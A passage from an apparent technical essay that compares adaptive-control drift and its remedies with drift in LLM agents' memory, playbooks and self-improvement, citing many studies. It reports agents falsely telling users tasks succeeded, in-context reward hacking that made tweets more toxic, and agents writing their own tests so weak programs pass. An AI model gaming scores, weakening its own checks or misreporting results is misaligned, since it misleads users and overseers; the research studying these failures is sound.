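In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool changes without notice. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests" and includes the new name in the tool definition sent with the next request. The agent still writes "attendees". The service accepts the call but ignores the unknown field, so it stores an event with no participants, and the agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

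Some changes were harder to see, such as the reversal of a 1-to-4 priority scale that the documentation did not explain. Across six models, agents succeeded in 63% of these tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Complete documentation did not solve the problem, because experienced agents rarely looked at it. They succeeded 26–49% of the time, compared with 88–100% for agents without experience.

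Success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Outdated experience also reduced success when it was stored in memory files, retrieved notes or reusable scripts, by 20–30 percentage points compared with 53 when it was in the conversation.

A controller can also miss a change in the system it controls during a quiet period, but the burst that follows produces the error it needs to correct its estimate. The agent gets no such error because the service sends the same acknowledgment for right and wrong calls. When agents read back the stored result after an outdated call, they corrected it in 94 of 97 cases.

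Xu and colleagues also found that histories written by researchers can hide the problem. When they wrote the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied the check along with the call. The agents then succeeded 88% of the time after a change, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier tasks themselves. Other experiments with planted histories may be just as sensitive to such details.

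### Raising a score and an unmeasured harm together

The outside world can also return a score. For example, an agent might write a tweet, see how much engagement it gets and rewrite it to get more. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4's tweets became more toxic in such a loop, according to *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The score measured engagement but not toxicity, so nothing in the loop discouraged it. Pan's team called this in-context reward hacking because the model exploits what the score leaves out while its weights stay fixed.

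Wan and colleagues define the effect by two ratings of a run, helpfulness $R_h$ and safety $R_s$. In-context reward hacking has occurred by step $t$ if

$$R_h(t) > R_h(1) \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(t) < R_s(1).$$

A 2026 replication of the tweet experiment counted the runs in which toxicity tended to rise. The share was 55% for GPT-3.5, 76% for GPT-4, 69% for Qwen2.5-72B and 85% for Llama-3.1-405B. Without any real trend, about half of the runs would show a rise by chance, so the result for GPT-3.5 is weak by this measure. GPT-3.5 also supplied the engagement scores, so no real audience took part. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

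In a second experiment, the agents used simulated tools for tasks such as deleting files, and GPT-4 judged 22–33% of the runs unsafe. When the simulation allowed up to two tool errors per run, the share of unsafe runs by GPT-3.5 rose from 10% to 32%. With up to three errors, it fell to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up earlier. Runs by GPT-4 showed no such rise.

A single reward can have a lasting effect if the agent stores it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulated service agent that granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The paper concludes that incidents like this one can trigger bad behavior through memory, without a gradual decline beforehand.

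### Feedback that is itself wrong

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a looser version of reward hacking, in which the feedback is wrong instead of incomplete. They swapped the expected outputs of two test cases in each of 184 programming problems. After every attempt, the model saw one failed test, either correct or swapped. It could revise its program up to eight times.

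All six models got worse over the turns. GPT-5 tended to satisfy the most recent test, so it often made a wrong change, then reverted it when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved steadily on the same kind of problems with correct tests. The models seldom hard-coded the wrong answer. More often, they revised their interpretation of the problem and solved a different one.

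Training a model to use feedback better can increase this weakness. After reinforcement learning on multi-turn programming, instances of this behavior in Qwen3 8B rose from 229 to 855. When Chen and colleagues added wrong tests to the training, the number fell to 85, but the model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests. Raising the adaptation gain in an adaptive controller involves a similar tradeoff, because it speeds up the response to both real and false errors.

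When a model judges an agent's revisions, its ratings can rise even though the work doesn't improve. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times, with a second copy of GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge's ratings went up while those of human readers eventually went down. A third copy that saw each essay without the earlier discussion rated it much as the humans did. The gap between the judge's ratings and the humans' was clear only when writer and judge saw the same amount of history, and it was smaller with GPT-4. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent that revised its own instructions raised its score purely by changing its wording, while identifying defects no more precisely than before.

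### Unmeasured effects and unmodeled dynamics

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes requirements that a score omits from those it measures incorrectly. An incorrectly measured requirement, such as a swapped test, resembles a faulty sensor in control engineering. A correct program can never pass the swapped test, so the error persists and keeps pushing the agent to change correct code, much as a constant disturbance kept the gain changing in Rohrs's simulations.

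An omitted requirement is closer to unmodeled dynamics. In both cases, the designer has left out something that has little effect in ordinary operation but a larger one when the loop pushes harder. A company that asks an agent for ever more engagement makes the same kind of mistake as an engineer who raises the gain because the simple model shows only benefits.

The comparison with unmodeled dynamics is loose because those dynamics affect the output that the controller measures. When the gain gets too high, the error starts to oscillate, and an operator can see it. Toxicity need not affect engagement, so the loop can look healthy, and even be stable in the engineering sense, while the harm increases. The comparison would be closer if the harm later reduced engagement, for example if offended readers left and the agent responded with even sharper tweets. None of these experiments includes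 such a delayed effect.

The wording of the goal also affects whether the harm levels off. Suppose a sharper tone increases both engagement and toxicity. If the agent has to reach a fixed level of engagement and each rewrite closes half of the remaining gap, it has closed 97% of the original gap after five rewrites, and toxicity levels off too. If it has to beat its previous tweet every time, the tone keeps getting sharper until the model refuses or someone intervenes.

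## Limiting how far an agent can adapt

After Rohrs's results, control engineers found several ways to stop an adapting parameter from drifting. Most of them keep the original adaptation law and subtract a correction $h$ from it:

$$\dot\theta = \text{original law} - h.$$

Annaswamy and Fradkov see a parallel in machine learning, where regularization keeps a network's weights small so that the network doesn't fit noise. Three of the repairs (the dead zone, leakage and projection) have rough counterparts in agents.

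### The scalar example with four repairs

In the worked example, a constant disturbance of 1 raised the feedback strength $k$ until the loop failed at $k = 16.2$, after about 20 minutes. The table shows the effect of the same disturbance under four other adaptation laws. The last column gives the size of a constant disturbance that, if it built up slowly, would still push $k$ past 16.2. These figures are calculations for this example and do not come from the literature.

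| Repair | Adaptation law | $k$ settles at | Remaining error | Error without disturbance | Fails above a disturbance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\dot k = x^2$ | never settles | – | 0 | 0 |
| Dead zone | $\dot k = x^2$ if $\lvert x\rvert > 0.2$, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Leakage | $\dot k = x^2 - 0.01k$ | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 6 |
| e-modification | $\dot k = x^2 - 0.05\lvert x\rvert k$ | 5 | 0.25 | usually 0 | 12 |
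| Projection | $\dot k = x^2$ while $k < 10$, then 0 | 10 | 0.11 | 0 | no limit |

With a dead zone, the controller treats any error below 0.2 as noise and stops adapting. It reaches $k = 6$ after about 40 seconds and stays there, but the error also stays at 0.2. The designer has to know how large the disturbances can get, because a disturbance of 4 would keep the error above 0.2 until $k$ reached 21, and the loop would fail before that.

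Leakage constantly pulls the parameter back toward a default, here zero. *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1982) added the term $-\sigma K$ to the law for a feedback gain $K$, which is why engineers also call the method σ-modification. The paper proved that if the system starts within a limited region, all signals end up in a bounded set around perfect tracking. Leakage causes an error of order $\sqrt\sigma$ even if the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant. In the scalar example, $\sqrt{0.01}$ is 0.1, which matches the table.

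That error arises because $k$ leaks away whenever $x$ is small. Once $k$ falls below 1, the plant is unstable, and $x$ grows until $x^2$ raises $k$ again. The error can burst several times before it settles at 0.1. If noise keeps $x$ near 0.001 while $k$ leaks away, the first burst reaches roughly 0.3.

Ioannou and Kokotovic's simulations show how limited the guarantee is. With an unmodeled lag of 0.05 seconds and a command of $3\sin 10t$, the error grew without bound with leakage $\sigma = 0$, 0.02 and 0.06 but stayed bounded at 0.08. With a slower command but a lag of 0.08 seconds, no amount of leakage kept the error bounded. Ioannou and Kokotovic recommend setting $\sigma$ to the largest lag the designer considers possible, so the method requires some knowledge of the unmodeled dynamics.

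Narendra and Annaswamy (1986), in *A New Adaptive Law for Robust Adaptation without Persistent Excitation*, used the error to set the strength of the leak as well as to drive the adaptation. Under this law, known as e-modification, the leak fades when the controller is doing well. If there is no disturbance, the error in their scalar example goes to zero from most starting points. For the general case without disturbance, they guarantee only that the signals stay bounded, unless the command is varied enough to identify the parameters.

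Projection sets a hard limit on the parameter. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011), in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, slow adaptation in a thin layer before the limit so that it does not stop abruptly. Because the limit holds regardless of the error, they can analyze the rest of the loop as a linear system with bounded coefficients. For linear plants whose full state the controller can measure, they prove that all signals stay bounded from any initial plant state.

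The proof assumes that the correct parameter value lies within a known bound and that the unmodeled dynamics are small enough. Doubling the parameter's allowed range halves the amount of unmodeled dynamics the proof allows. For pure time delays, it essentially requires a plant that is stable without control, and the plant in the scalar example is not stable without control.

A wrong bound removes the protection. If the two lags in the example are really 0.2 seconds each instead of 0.1, the loop becomes unstable at $k = 6.4$, and a cap of 10 is too high to prevent it. Under a disturbance of 1, the dead zone leaves $k$ at 6, just below that limit, and the two leaky laws still hold it near 5.

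### Updating only on repeated or verified evidence

An agent that rewrites its memory after every task has no dead zone, so a single unlucky result can change how it handles all later tasks. The nearest counterpart to a dead zone is a rule that leaves the memory unchanged until the evidence for a change is strong enough.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, built such a rule into an agent that decides each day how much to irrigate a field. After a season, the agent may condense its experience into short principles and add them to the context of later decisions:

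$$m_{e+1} = \begin{cases} G(m_e, \tau_e) & \text{if the trigger fires},\\ m_e & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $m_e$ is the stored context in season $e$, $\tau_e$ is the record of that season, and $G$ is the procedure that writes the principles. The trigger fires only if a pattern recurs, for example if a simulator has repeatedly corrected the same kind of proposal. Each principle is stored with its exceptions and the evidence for it. The agent cannot change the soil model, the scoring or the safety limits.

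The researchers replayed weather and soil records from Michigan, Texas and Colorado and scored each controller by a penalty that combines water use, crop stress, runoff and leaching. Removing the stored context raised the penalty from 103.0 to 157.5 and water use from 3.40 to 4.41 mm. In a separate run over nine consecutive seasons, the penalty peaked at 272 in the fifth year and then fell.

These results show that the memory was useful, but they don't show whether the trigger helped, because the paper only compared versions with and without memory. Testing the trigger would require a third version that updates its memory after every season. The paper also doesn't give the trigger's threshold. In the nine-season run, at most eight updates could have affected a later season, which is too few to reveal slow drift.

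A dead zone prevents drift under a constant disturbance because it blocks small errors even if they never stop. A recurrence rule protects against noise by blocking rare errors, but it lets persistent ones through. If a faulty sensor reads slightly too dry every day, the pattern recurs all season and the agent may learn to overwater. A constant bias also caused the drift in Rohrs's simulations.

Verification can catch a bias if the check is independent of the bias's source. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the hospital agent did far better when it stored only results that matched known correct answers than when it stored everything. This is more direct evidence for gated updates than the irrigation study provides, but a deployed agent rarely has correct answers to check against.

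Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*, replace the known answers with a comparison between models. In their system, GT-MCP, three different language models answer the same question. A controller splits each answer into separate claims and gives the answer a trust score based on three things:

- how well a graph of previously validated claims supports it
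- how closely it agrees with the other two answers
- how far the incoming text departs from the validated context

Only the highest-scoring answer may update the context. If the departure exceeds a threshold, the controller quarantines poorly supported text and restores an earlier checkpoint.

In a 500-turn test against an adversary that kept adapting its attacks, drift stayed within bounds in 99.6% of turns, and the controller restored a checkpoint in the other two turns (0.4%). No injected instruction got past the controller. The two percentages probably come from a single measurement, because the controller restores a checkpoint when the drift score passes the threshold.

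That score measures the distance from the current validated context, which moves with every accepted answer. A sudden attack stands out, but a long series of small steps in one direction might never cross the threshold, and later checkpoints would include the accumulated change. An error that all three models share could also pass. The test covered deliberate attacks, so it provides little evidence about errors that an agent introduces itself.

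Only the idea of the dead zone transfers to memory filters. The guarantee from control theory relies on a known limit on the disturbance and an error signal whose size the controller can measure, and a memory filter usually has neither.

### Leakage, reminders and forgetting

Leakage combines two effects that come apart in agents. With $\dot k = x^2 - \sigma k$, the parameter at time $t$ is

$$k(t) = k(0)e^{-\sigma t} + \int_0^t e^{-\sigma(t-s)}x(s)^2\,ds.$$

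Old errors fade exponentially, with a time constant of 100 seconds at $\sigma = 0.01$. Without new errors, $k$ returns to zero, the default that the designer chose, so forgetting also restores the default. In an agent, however, a method may restore the goal or remove history without doing both.

| Method | What happens to old text | What it pulls toward |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reminder | stays in the context | the assigned goal |
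| Anchor exchange | stays in the context | the usual assistant style |
| Sliding window | disappears after a fixed number of turns | no particular goal |
| Compaction | becomes a summary | whatever the summary states |
| Fresh session | disappears completely | standing instructions and trained habits |

A model that forgets its instructions falls back on its training, which may differ from what the user wants. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Yan and colleagues found in 2024 that models gradually forget constraints set by a user and return to their default way of responding. Suppose a user tells a coding agent at the start never to edit the database schema. If a sliding window drops that message, the agent may edit the schema because programmers doing the same task usually would. A harness that discards old turns therefore has to keep the user's instructions outside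 the sliding window.

Forgetting earlier context also doesn't remove errors that the agent keeps copying. In Serval's experiment, a window containing only the latest answer would still have included the wrong count. Sliding windows helped in the running-sum task, but they can't correct the error if the last total is wrong.

Reminders have the opposite weakness, since they leave the harmful text in place and compete with it. The leak in a controller grows in proportion to the parameter's distance from its default, so it eventually outweighs any bounded push. Experiments by Dongre and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues show that reminders and anchors can reduce an agent's drift. But a reminder's wording stays the same however far the agent has drifted, and no one has shown that its pull grows with the drift, so the controller's guarantee does not transfer.

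The counterpart of e-modification would be for the harness to send a reminder only when it detects a departure, and to send reminders more often if the departure grows. This would leave useful history undisturbed while the agent is working well. However, the harness would need a reliable way to measure the departure, and Serval's tests suggest that a single reminder is often not enough.

### A state with a known rate of return

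A designer can get a real leak by keeping the adapting quantity outside the model. Subaharan did this with an agent's mood, a set of three numbers for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. A word-list program rated the latest exchange, including the user's words, and a formula combined this rating $\hat a_t$ with the current mood $a_t$:

$$u_{t+1} = \mu u_t + (1-\mu)(\hat a_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}.$$

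The number $\mu$ is the inertia, and $u_t$ is the latest change in mood. The user turned hostile at turn 6 of 25 and conciliatory at turn 14.

Pleasantness became positive again at an inertia of 0 or 0.8, but not at 0.95. Subaharan also measured hysteresis, the area between the mood's downward and return paths. It was 4.36 at an inertia of 0, 6.85 at 0.8 and 21.19 at 0.95, so the mood depended more on its past as inertia increased.

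The formula alone predicts the failure at high inertia. When the rating is constant, the mood oscillates around it, and each turn multiplies the size of the oscillation by $\sqrt\mu$. At $\mu = 0.8$, the oscillation halves in about six turns. At $\mu = 0.95$, halving takes 27 turns, which is longer than the whole conversation, so the mood would probably have recovered in a longer conversation. Adding inertia to stop an agent from overreacting also makes it slower to recover from a real disturbance.

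The comparison with an agent that had no stored mood is less favorable to the method. That agent is also counted as never recovering, but its rating stayed near zero throughout, so it had little to recover from. Ratings fell clearly only in the versions that described the mood in the prompt, so feeding the mood back may have caused much of the drop.

The control guarantee applies to the stored mood, because bounded ratings produce a bounded mood for any inertia below 1. It doesn't extend to the text the model writes, and the study measured recovery in the stored mood rather than through independent ratings of the agent's replies.

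### Limits on internal activations

Projection requires a quantity that the designer can measure and limit while the system runs. In a language model, this could be its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for a direction in these numbers that shows how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

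Three open models answered 240 questions in the roles of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and also as themselves. Subtracting the average activations of the role-playing answers from those of the normal answers gives the Assistant Axis. The component of the activations along this axis is high when the model behaves like an assistant and low when it takes on another character.

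Their method, activation capping, sets a floor $\tau$ for this component:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the component of $h$ along it. With a floor of 5, the method adds $2v$ if the component is 3 and changes nothing if the component is 7. In the best version for Qwen 3 32B, Lu and colleagues applied the floor in eight of the model's 64 layers.

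They tested the method on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning the model a character. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Llama 3.3 70B had encouraged a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With the floor in place, it identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

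The replays used the original user messages, although a real user would have responded differently to the better answers. They therefore show that capping changes the model's replies, but they do not test the whole feedback loop.

This drift may also differ from the kind projection was designed to stop. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend mainly on the current input and to accumulate little over time, unlike an adapted parameter. Models stayed close to their usual role in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues did not test agents with tools, reasoning models or the largest commercial models.

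Choosing the floor raises the same difficulty as choosing the cap on $k$. Lu and colleagues got the best results with the floor at the 25th percentile of all their recorded answers, which is close to the average for normal assistant answers. So the floor probably affects many ordinary answers too, whereas the cap of 10 in the scalar example has no effect until $k$ reaches it.

A floor that suits one language may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, where 1 means the same direction. A floor calibrated on English would leave the model's normal state unchanged in English but shift it in the other 30 languages. The shift would generally be largest in languages with little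 text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether it would make the answers better or worse.

The guarantee transfers only in part. The floor certainly holds in the layers where the software enforces it, but this does not guarantee that the model's behavior stays bounded. Matsutani and colleagues could derive a bound on the plant from the bound on the parameter because they had equations for everything else in the loop. In the models that Lu and colleagues studied, the main directions that distinguish characters explain only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. A model can keep its position on the Assistant Axis and still repeat an error or pursue an outdated goal.

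### Limits on actions

A check outside the model can limit what the agent does, whatever its context contains. In Mímir, the language model only proposes an amount of water. Ordinary code computes the largest amount the soil can absorb and cuts the proposal down to that limit if necessary:

$$0 \le I_t \le \max(0,\ FC - S_t - \hat P).$$

$I_t$ is the irrigation, $FC$ is the most water the root zone can hold, $S_t$ is the water already there, and $\hat P$ is the expected useful rain. Text in the agent's memory cannot change this limit.

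In one example from the paper, the soil held 19.7 mm of water and could hold 71.8 mm, with no rain expected, so the limit allowed up to 52.1 mm of irrigation. The model first proposed 8 mm, already well below the limit. After a simulation showed that the soil would stay moist enough without irrigation, the model reduced its proposal to 4 mm and then to zero.

Removing the limit raised the cost from 147.2 to 259.9, while average water use hardly changed. The limit therefore seems to matter mainly on the few days when a proposal is far off. In a separate test, removing the simulator raised the cost from 149.5 to 730.5, and the agent irrigated far too little, which an upper limit cannot correct. Liu and colleagues note that the limit doesn't guarantee enough water if the forecast is wrong.

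It is easy to guarantee that a limit of this kind holds, or that a coding agent runs only commands on an approved list. But such limits restrict the controller's output, whereas projection restricts the adapting parameter. They resemble an actuator with a limited range, which can make an unstable plant harder to control. If the correction in the scalar example could never exceed 2, a disturbance of 1 would make any error above 1 grow without bound, however well $k$ had adapted.

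An agent can get into the same position if it lacks permission for the action that would correct a mistake. Suppose it is allowed to start cloud servers but not shut them down, and a script it wrote keeps starting new ones by mistake. Every command passes the check, and the bill keeps growing until a person intervenes.

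## Choosing what an agent learns from and how fast

Dead zones, leakage and projection limit how far a parameter can move. Engineers can also give the controller more informative data, slow its adaptation, or test a new controller before it takes over.

### Input that reveals every parameter

Åström blamed the drift in Rohrs's simulations on a command that was too simple for the number of parameters. Persistent excitation makes this requirement exact. Let $w$ be the vector of signals that the adapted parameters multiply. There must be a window length $T$ and a positive number $\delta$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

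$$\int_t^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \;\ge\; \delta I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inequality means that no combination of parameters can change without affecting the data. Rohrs's constant command violates this condition, because his two gains could drift along a line without changing the control input.

For a linear plant, a constant input can determine one parameter, and each sine wave at a new frequency can determine two more. A controller with seven parameters therefore needs a constant and three frequencies, or four frequencies without a constant.

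One practical remedy is to add a small, varied test signal, such as $0.2\sin 3t$ on top of the command of 2, which makes both gains identifiable. But if the output follows the reference model, the average squared signal is still 1,600 times weaker in the direction of the drift than in the other direction. Halving the test signal's amplitude would make the average squared signal in the drift direction another four times weaker, so noise could easily outweigh it.

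The other remedy is to switch adaptation off while the input is constant. This prevents drift, but the plant may change in the meantime. Tsakalis proves that dead zones, which also pause adaptation, can't rule out large bursts when the plant's parameters vary, however slowly.

### Varying the lessons an agent reads

Some agents write down lessons after their tasks and read them in the prompt of every later task. If the prompt always includes the whole "playbook", the results show only the combined effect of its lessons, just as a constant command shows only the combined effect of two gains.

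In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and randomly included each block in a practice task with probability one half. The difference in success rate with and without a block estimates the block's average effect. Over $n$ practice runs, the variance of this estimate is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of success on a given task. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, 400 runs give a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. This is too imprecise to measure the effects of most single lessons, so the researchers tested lessons in blocks.

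The measured effects often contradicted the agent's own ratings. One playbook had a rule that the agent must always give a non-empty answer when it ended a task. The agent had rated this rule helpful 123 times and never harmful, but many tasks expected no answer. Qwen3.8-27B answered 69.0% of these tasks with such rules in the prompt and 37.5% without them. Across 81 blocks, the rank correlation between ratings and measured effects was only 0.21.

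Pham and colleagues tested the method with three open models on three benchmarks, using two memory systems: ACE, which adds new lessons to a list, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites all its notes after each batch of tasks. The average score was 66.9 out of 100, compared with 55.5 for the whole playbook and 54.1 for none. Most of the gain came from building three playbooks for each combination, testing them on fresh practice tasks, and choosing the best whole playbook or none, which gave 66.4. Measuring blocks helped most when every whole playbook was harmful but contained some useful lessons.

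A test can expose a wrong assumption only if its result depends on that assumption. In the experiments with changed tools, reading back the stored result almost always exposed an outdated call. Tests that an agent writes itself can easily miss a wrong assumption. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models improve programs that play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model edited both the program and its tests. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation that altered the game's dynamics, for example by sometimes repeating an action.

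More careful reasoning about the same evidence has a limit. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of rejecting a good change and $\beta$ the probability of accepting a bad one. Guo and colleagues show that

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, between 0 and 1, measures how differently good and bad changes look in the evidence available to the agent. If TV is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, which is hardly better than the 1.0 of a coin toss. Only new evidence can improve on this.

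### Slow and normalized adaptation

Averaging theory explains why slow adaptation is usually safer. If a parameter barely changes while the signals in the loop go through many cycles, only the signals' average effect on it matters. An engineer can then replace the oscillating terms in the adaptation law with their averages and study a much simpler equation.

Suppose that $w$ contains sine waves of amplitude $a_i$ and that the parameter is wrong by $\tilde\theta$. The loop turns each wave into an error of amplitude $h_ia_i\tilde\theta$ with a phase shift of $\varphi_i$. On average,

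$$\dot{\tilde\theta} \approx -\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\sum_i a_i^2h_i\cos\varphi_i\Big)\tilde\theta,$$

so the parameter approaches its correct value if the sum is positive. For example, a slow wave with $a = 1$, $h = 0.7$ and a shift of 45° contributes $+0.49$. A fast wave with $h = 0.1$ and a shift of 135° contributes $-0.07a^2$, which outweighs the slow wave only if its amplitude exceeds about 2.6. A slowly adapting loop can therefore be stable even if some of its signals exceed the 90° limit of the early proofs.

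Slow adaptation only delays the drift that a constant disturbance causes. In the worked example that failed after about 20 minutes, cutting the adaptation gain to a tenth would postpone the failure to a little over three hours.

Normalization divides the update by the size of the signal, so that a large signal can't make adaptation too fast. For the MIT rule, this gives

$$\dot\theta = -\frac{g\,e\,y_m}{1+y_m^2}.$$

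In the earlier example, the loop was unstable when $R^2$, the square of the command, exceeded 1. With $k_m = 1$, normalization replaces $R^2$ with $R^2/(1+R^2)$, which stays below 1 for every constant command. The designer still has to choose $g$ carefully, because doubling it makes the loop unstable when $R$ exceeds 1.

For an agent, slow adaptation could mean revising its instructions or memory between tasks instead of at every step, before the task's outcome is known. Normalization could mean limiting how much any one task can change the memory, no matter how long that task's log is.

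There is little direct evidence about the best timing. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ACE, tested playbooks that stayed fixed after training and playbooks that changed after every test task. Neither type had access to correct answers. On two financial benchmarks, the fixed playbooks averaged 77.1% and the changing ones 72.9%. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, the fixed playbooks scored 57.2% and the changing ones 56.1%, while a trained playbook that kept changing reached 59.5%. The fixed playbooks came from several passes through separate training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

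Slowness also delays recovery from a real disturbance, as Subaharan's mood experiment showed.

### The filter in L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control tries to avoid this drawback by letting the parameter estimates change quickly and using a low-pass filter in front of the control input to smooth their effect on the plant. For instance, a simple filter with a bandwidth of 5 radians per second reduces an oscillation at 50 radians per second to about 10% of its amplitude.

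According to *L1 adaptive control*, an overview by supporters of the method, the filter separates the speed of adaptation from robustness, so the designer can let the controller adapt as fast as the hardware allows and settle the tradeoff by choosing the filter. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* derives the simplest case from an ordinary proportional-integral controller by feeding the integrator the error of a running prediction and smoothing the controller's output with the filter.

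Critics doubt that this adds much. *What is L1 adaptive control* argues that when the controller can measure the plant's full state, the method is standard model reference adaptive control with a filter and has almost the same stability proof. *L1-Adaptive Control*, a critical analysis from 2014, found that the filter worsened the guaranteed performance and stability margin for a simple plant. It also warned that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability and make the loop less robust to unmodeled dynamics. Supporters of the method rejected these criticisms.

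The filter in the example delays an oscillation at 5 radians per second by 45°, which reduces the loop's safety margin. But a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the actual loop performs worse, because guaranteed bounds can be far from the true limit.

An agent could also record lessons immediately but apply them widely only after more evidence supports them. *RIZZ* (2026) proposes separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for families of such groups and for all tasks. A lesson should move to a broader playbook only if evidence from several groups supports it. This limits the damage a bad lesson can do, but useful lessons take longer to reach other tasks.

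### Small changes and context collapse

A fitted model may be accurate only near the current controller, so Anderson recommends changing controllers in small steps. In his example with the neglected lag, raising the gain to 2, 4 and then 8, instead of jumping to 100, gives overshoots of zero, 2% and 11%. The simple model predicts no overshoot at any gain, so the engineer can discover the missing lag from the overshoot while the loop still settles well.

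An agent's memory can also change too much at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a case of this, which they call context collapse, in a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model reached with no notes.

In ACE, one model call draws lessons from the agent's work and another writes short new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, so the existing entries keep their wording. ACE completed 76.2% of the standard AppWorld tasks with these incremental updates, compared with 67.3% when the model rewrote the whole playbook each time. This comparison is stronger evidence for small edits than the single collapse.

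Later results are less favorable to ACE. In the eight model and benchmark combinations where Pham and colleagues tested both systems under comparable feedback, agents averaged 51.6 with whole ACE playbooks, 61.3 with Dynamic Cheatsheet's rewritten notes, and 53.8 with neither. Most of the gap between the two systems came from Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld, which scored 19.2 with ACE and 83.1 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Their version of ACE deleted lessons only when merging near-duplicates, although the original design also allows pruning. Small edits protect good lessons from sudden loss but don't remove bad ones, so the playbook resembles an adaptation law without leakage.

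The harm from a bad lesson also depends on how often it applies. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added harmful advice at every fifth step of training on a financial task, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. The rule about non-empty answers did more damage because it governs the last step of every AppWorld task.

Rewriting can also break work that was already correct. *SpecForge* (2026), which presents a rival method, describes an ACE run that rewrote all its descriptions of a program's behavior whenever the playbook changed. One rewrite broke two correct descriptions and lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.604. The next two rounds were spent mostly on recovering from this, and the score ended at 0.717.

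### Switching only on outside evidence

A cautious engineer also keeps the old controller until data support the new one. Guo and colleagues built this rule into a method called SEAL. Before a new game-playing program replaces the current one, a fixed audit runs both on hidden games. If $b$ is the current program's score and $c$ the new one's, the new program takes over only if

$$c \ge b - \delta,$$

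where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. Otherwise the old program and its tests stay in place, and the agent learns only that its change was rejected.

On the game Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score of all six models tested, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. Showing the agent its audit scores lowered the average for most models and raised it for none. Results varied widely across each model's three runs.

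In a smaller comparison, four models each proposed the same number of changes under different rules. Final scores averaged 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep a change, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the old version after a failed test, even if the agent had written the test. A run's last program scored an average of 6.9 points below its best without protection, and an average of at most 0.5 points below with either rule.

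SEAL can still allow slow drift because it compares each program only with the one before it. If every accepted change lowered the score by 5%, twenty in a row would lower it by 64%. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version would prevent this. The audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a program whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 but whose final evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

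### Starting afresh

A reset stops drift for a while but discards what the controller has learned. In the worked example, resetting the feedback strength to 2 every 15 minutes would prevent the failure at 19.5 minutes. But each reset would raise the error from less than 0.1 back to 1, and the engineer would have to know how long the drift takes to cause a failure.

Pham and colleagues' results for agents show both the benefit and the drawback of starting without a playbook. The middle column averages scores over three playbooks. The last column gives the score of their own method, which could choose the best of the three.

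| Model and benchmark | No playbook | Whole ACE playbook | Selected playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld (pass/fail feedback) | 78.4 | 19.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | 43.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, WebShop | 44.4 | 60.3 | 63.1 |
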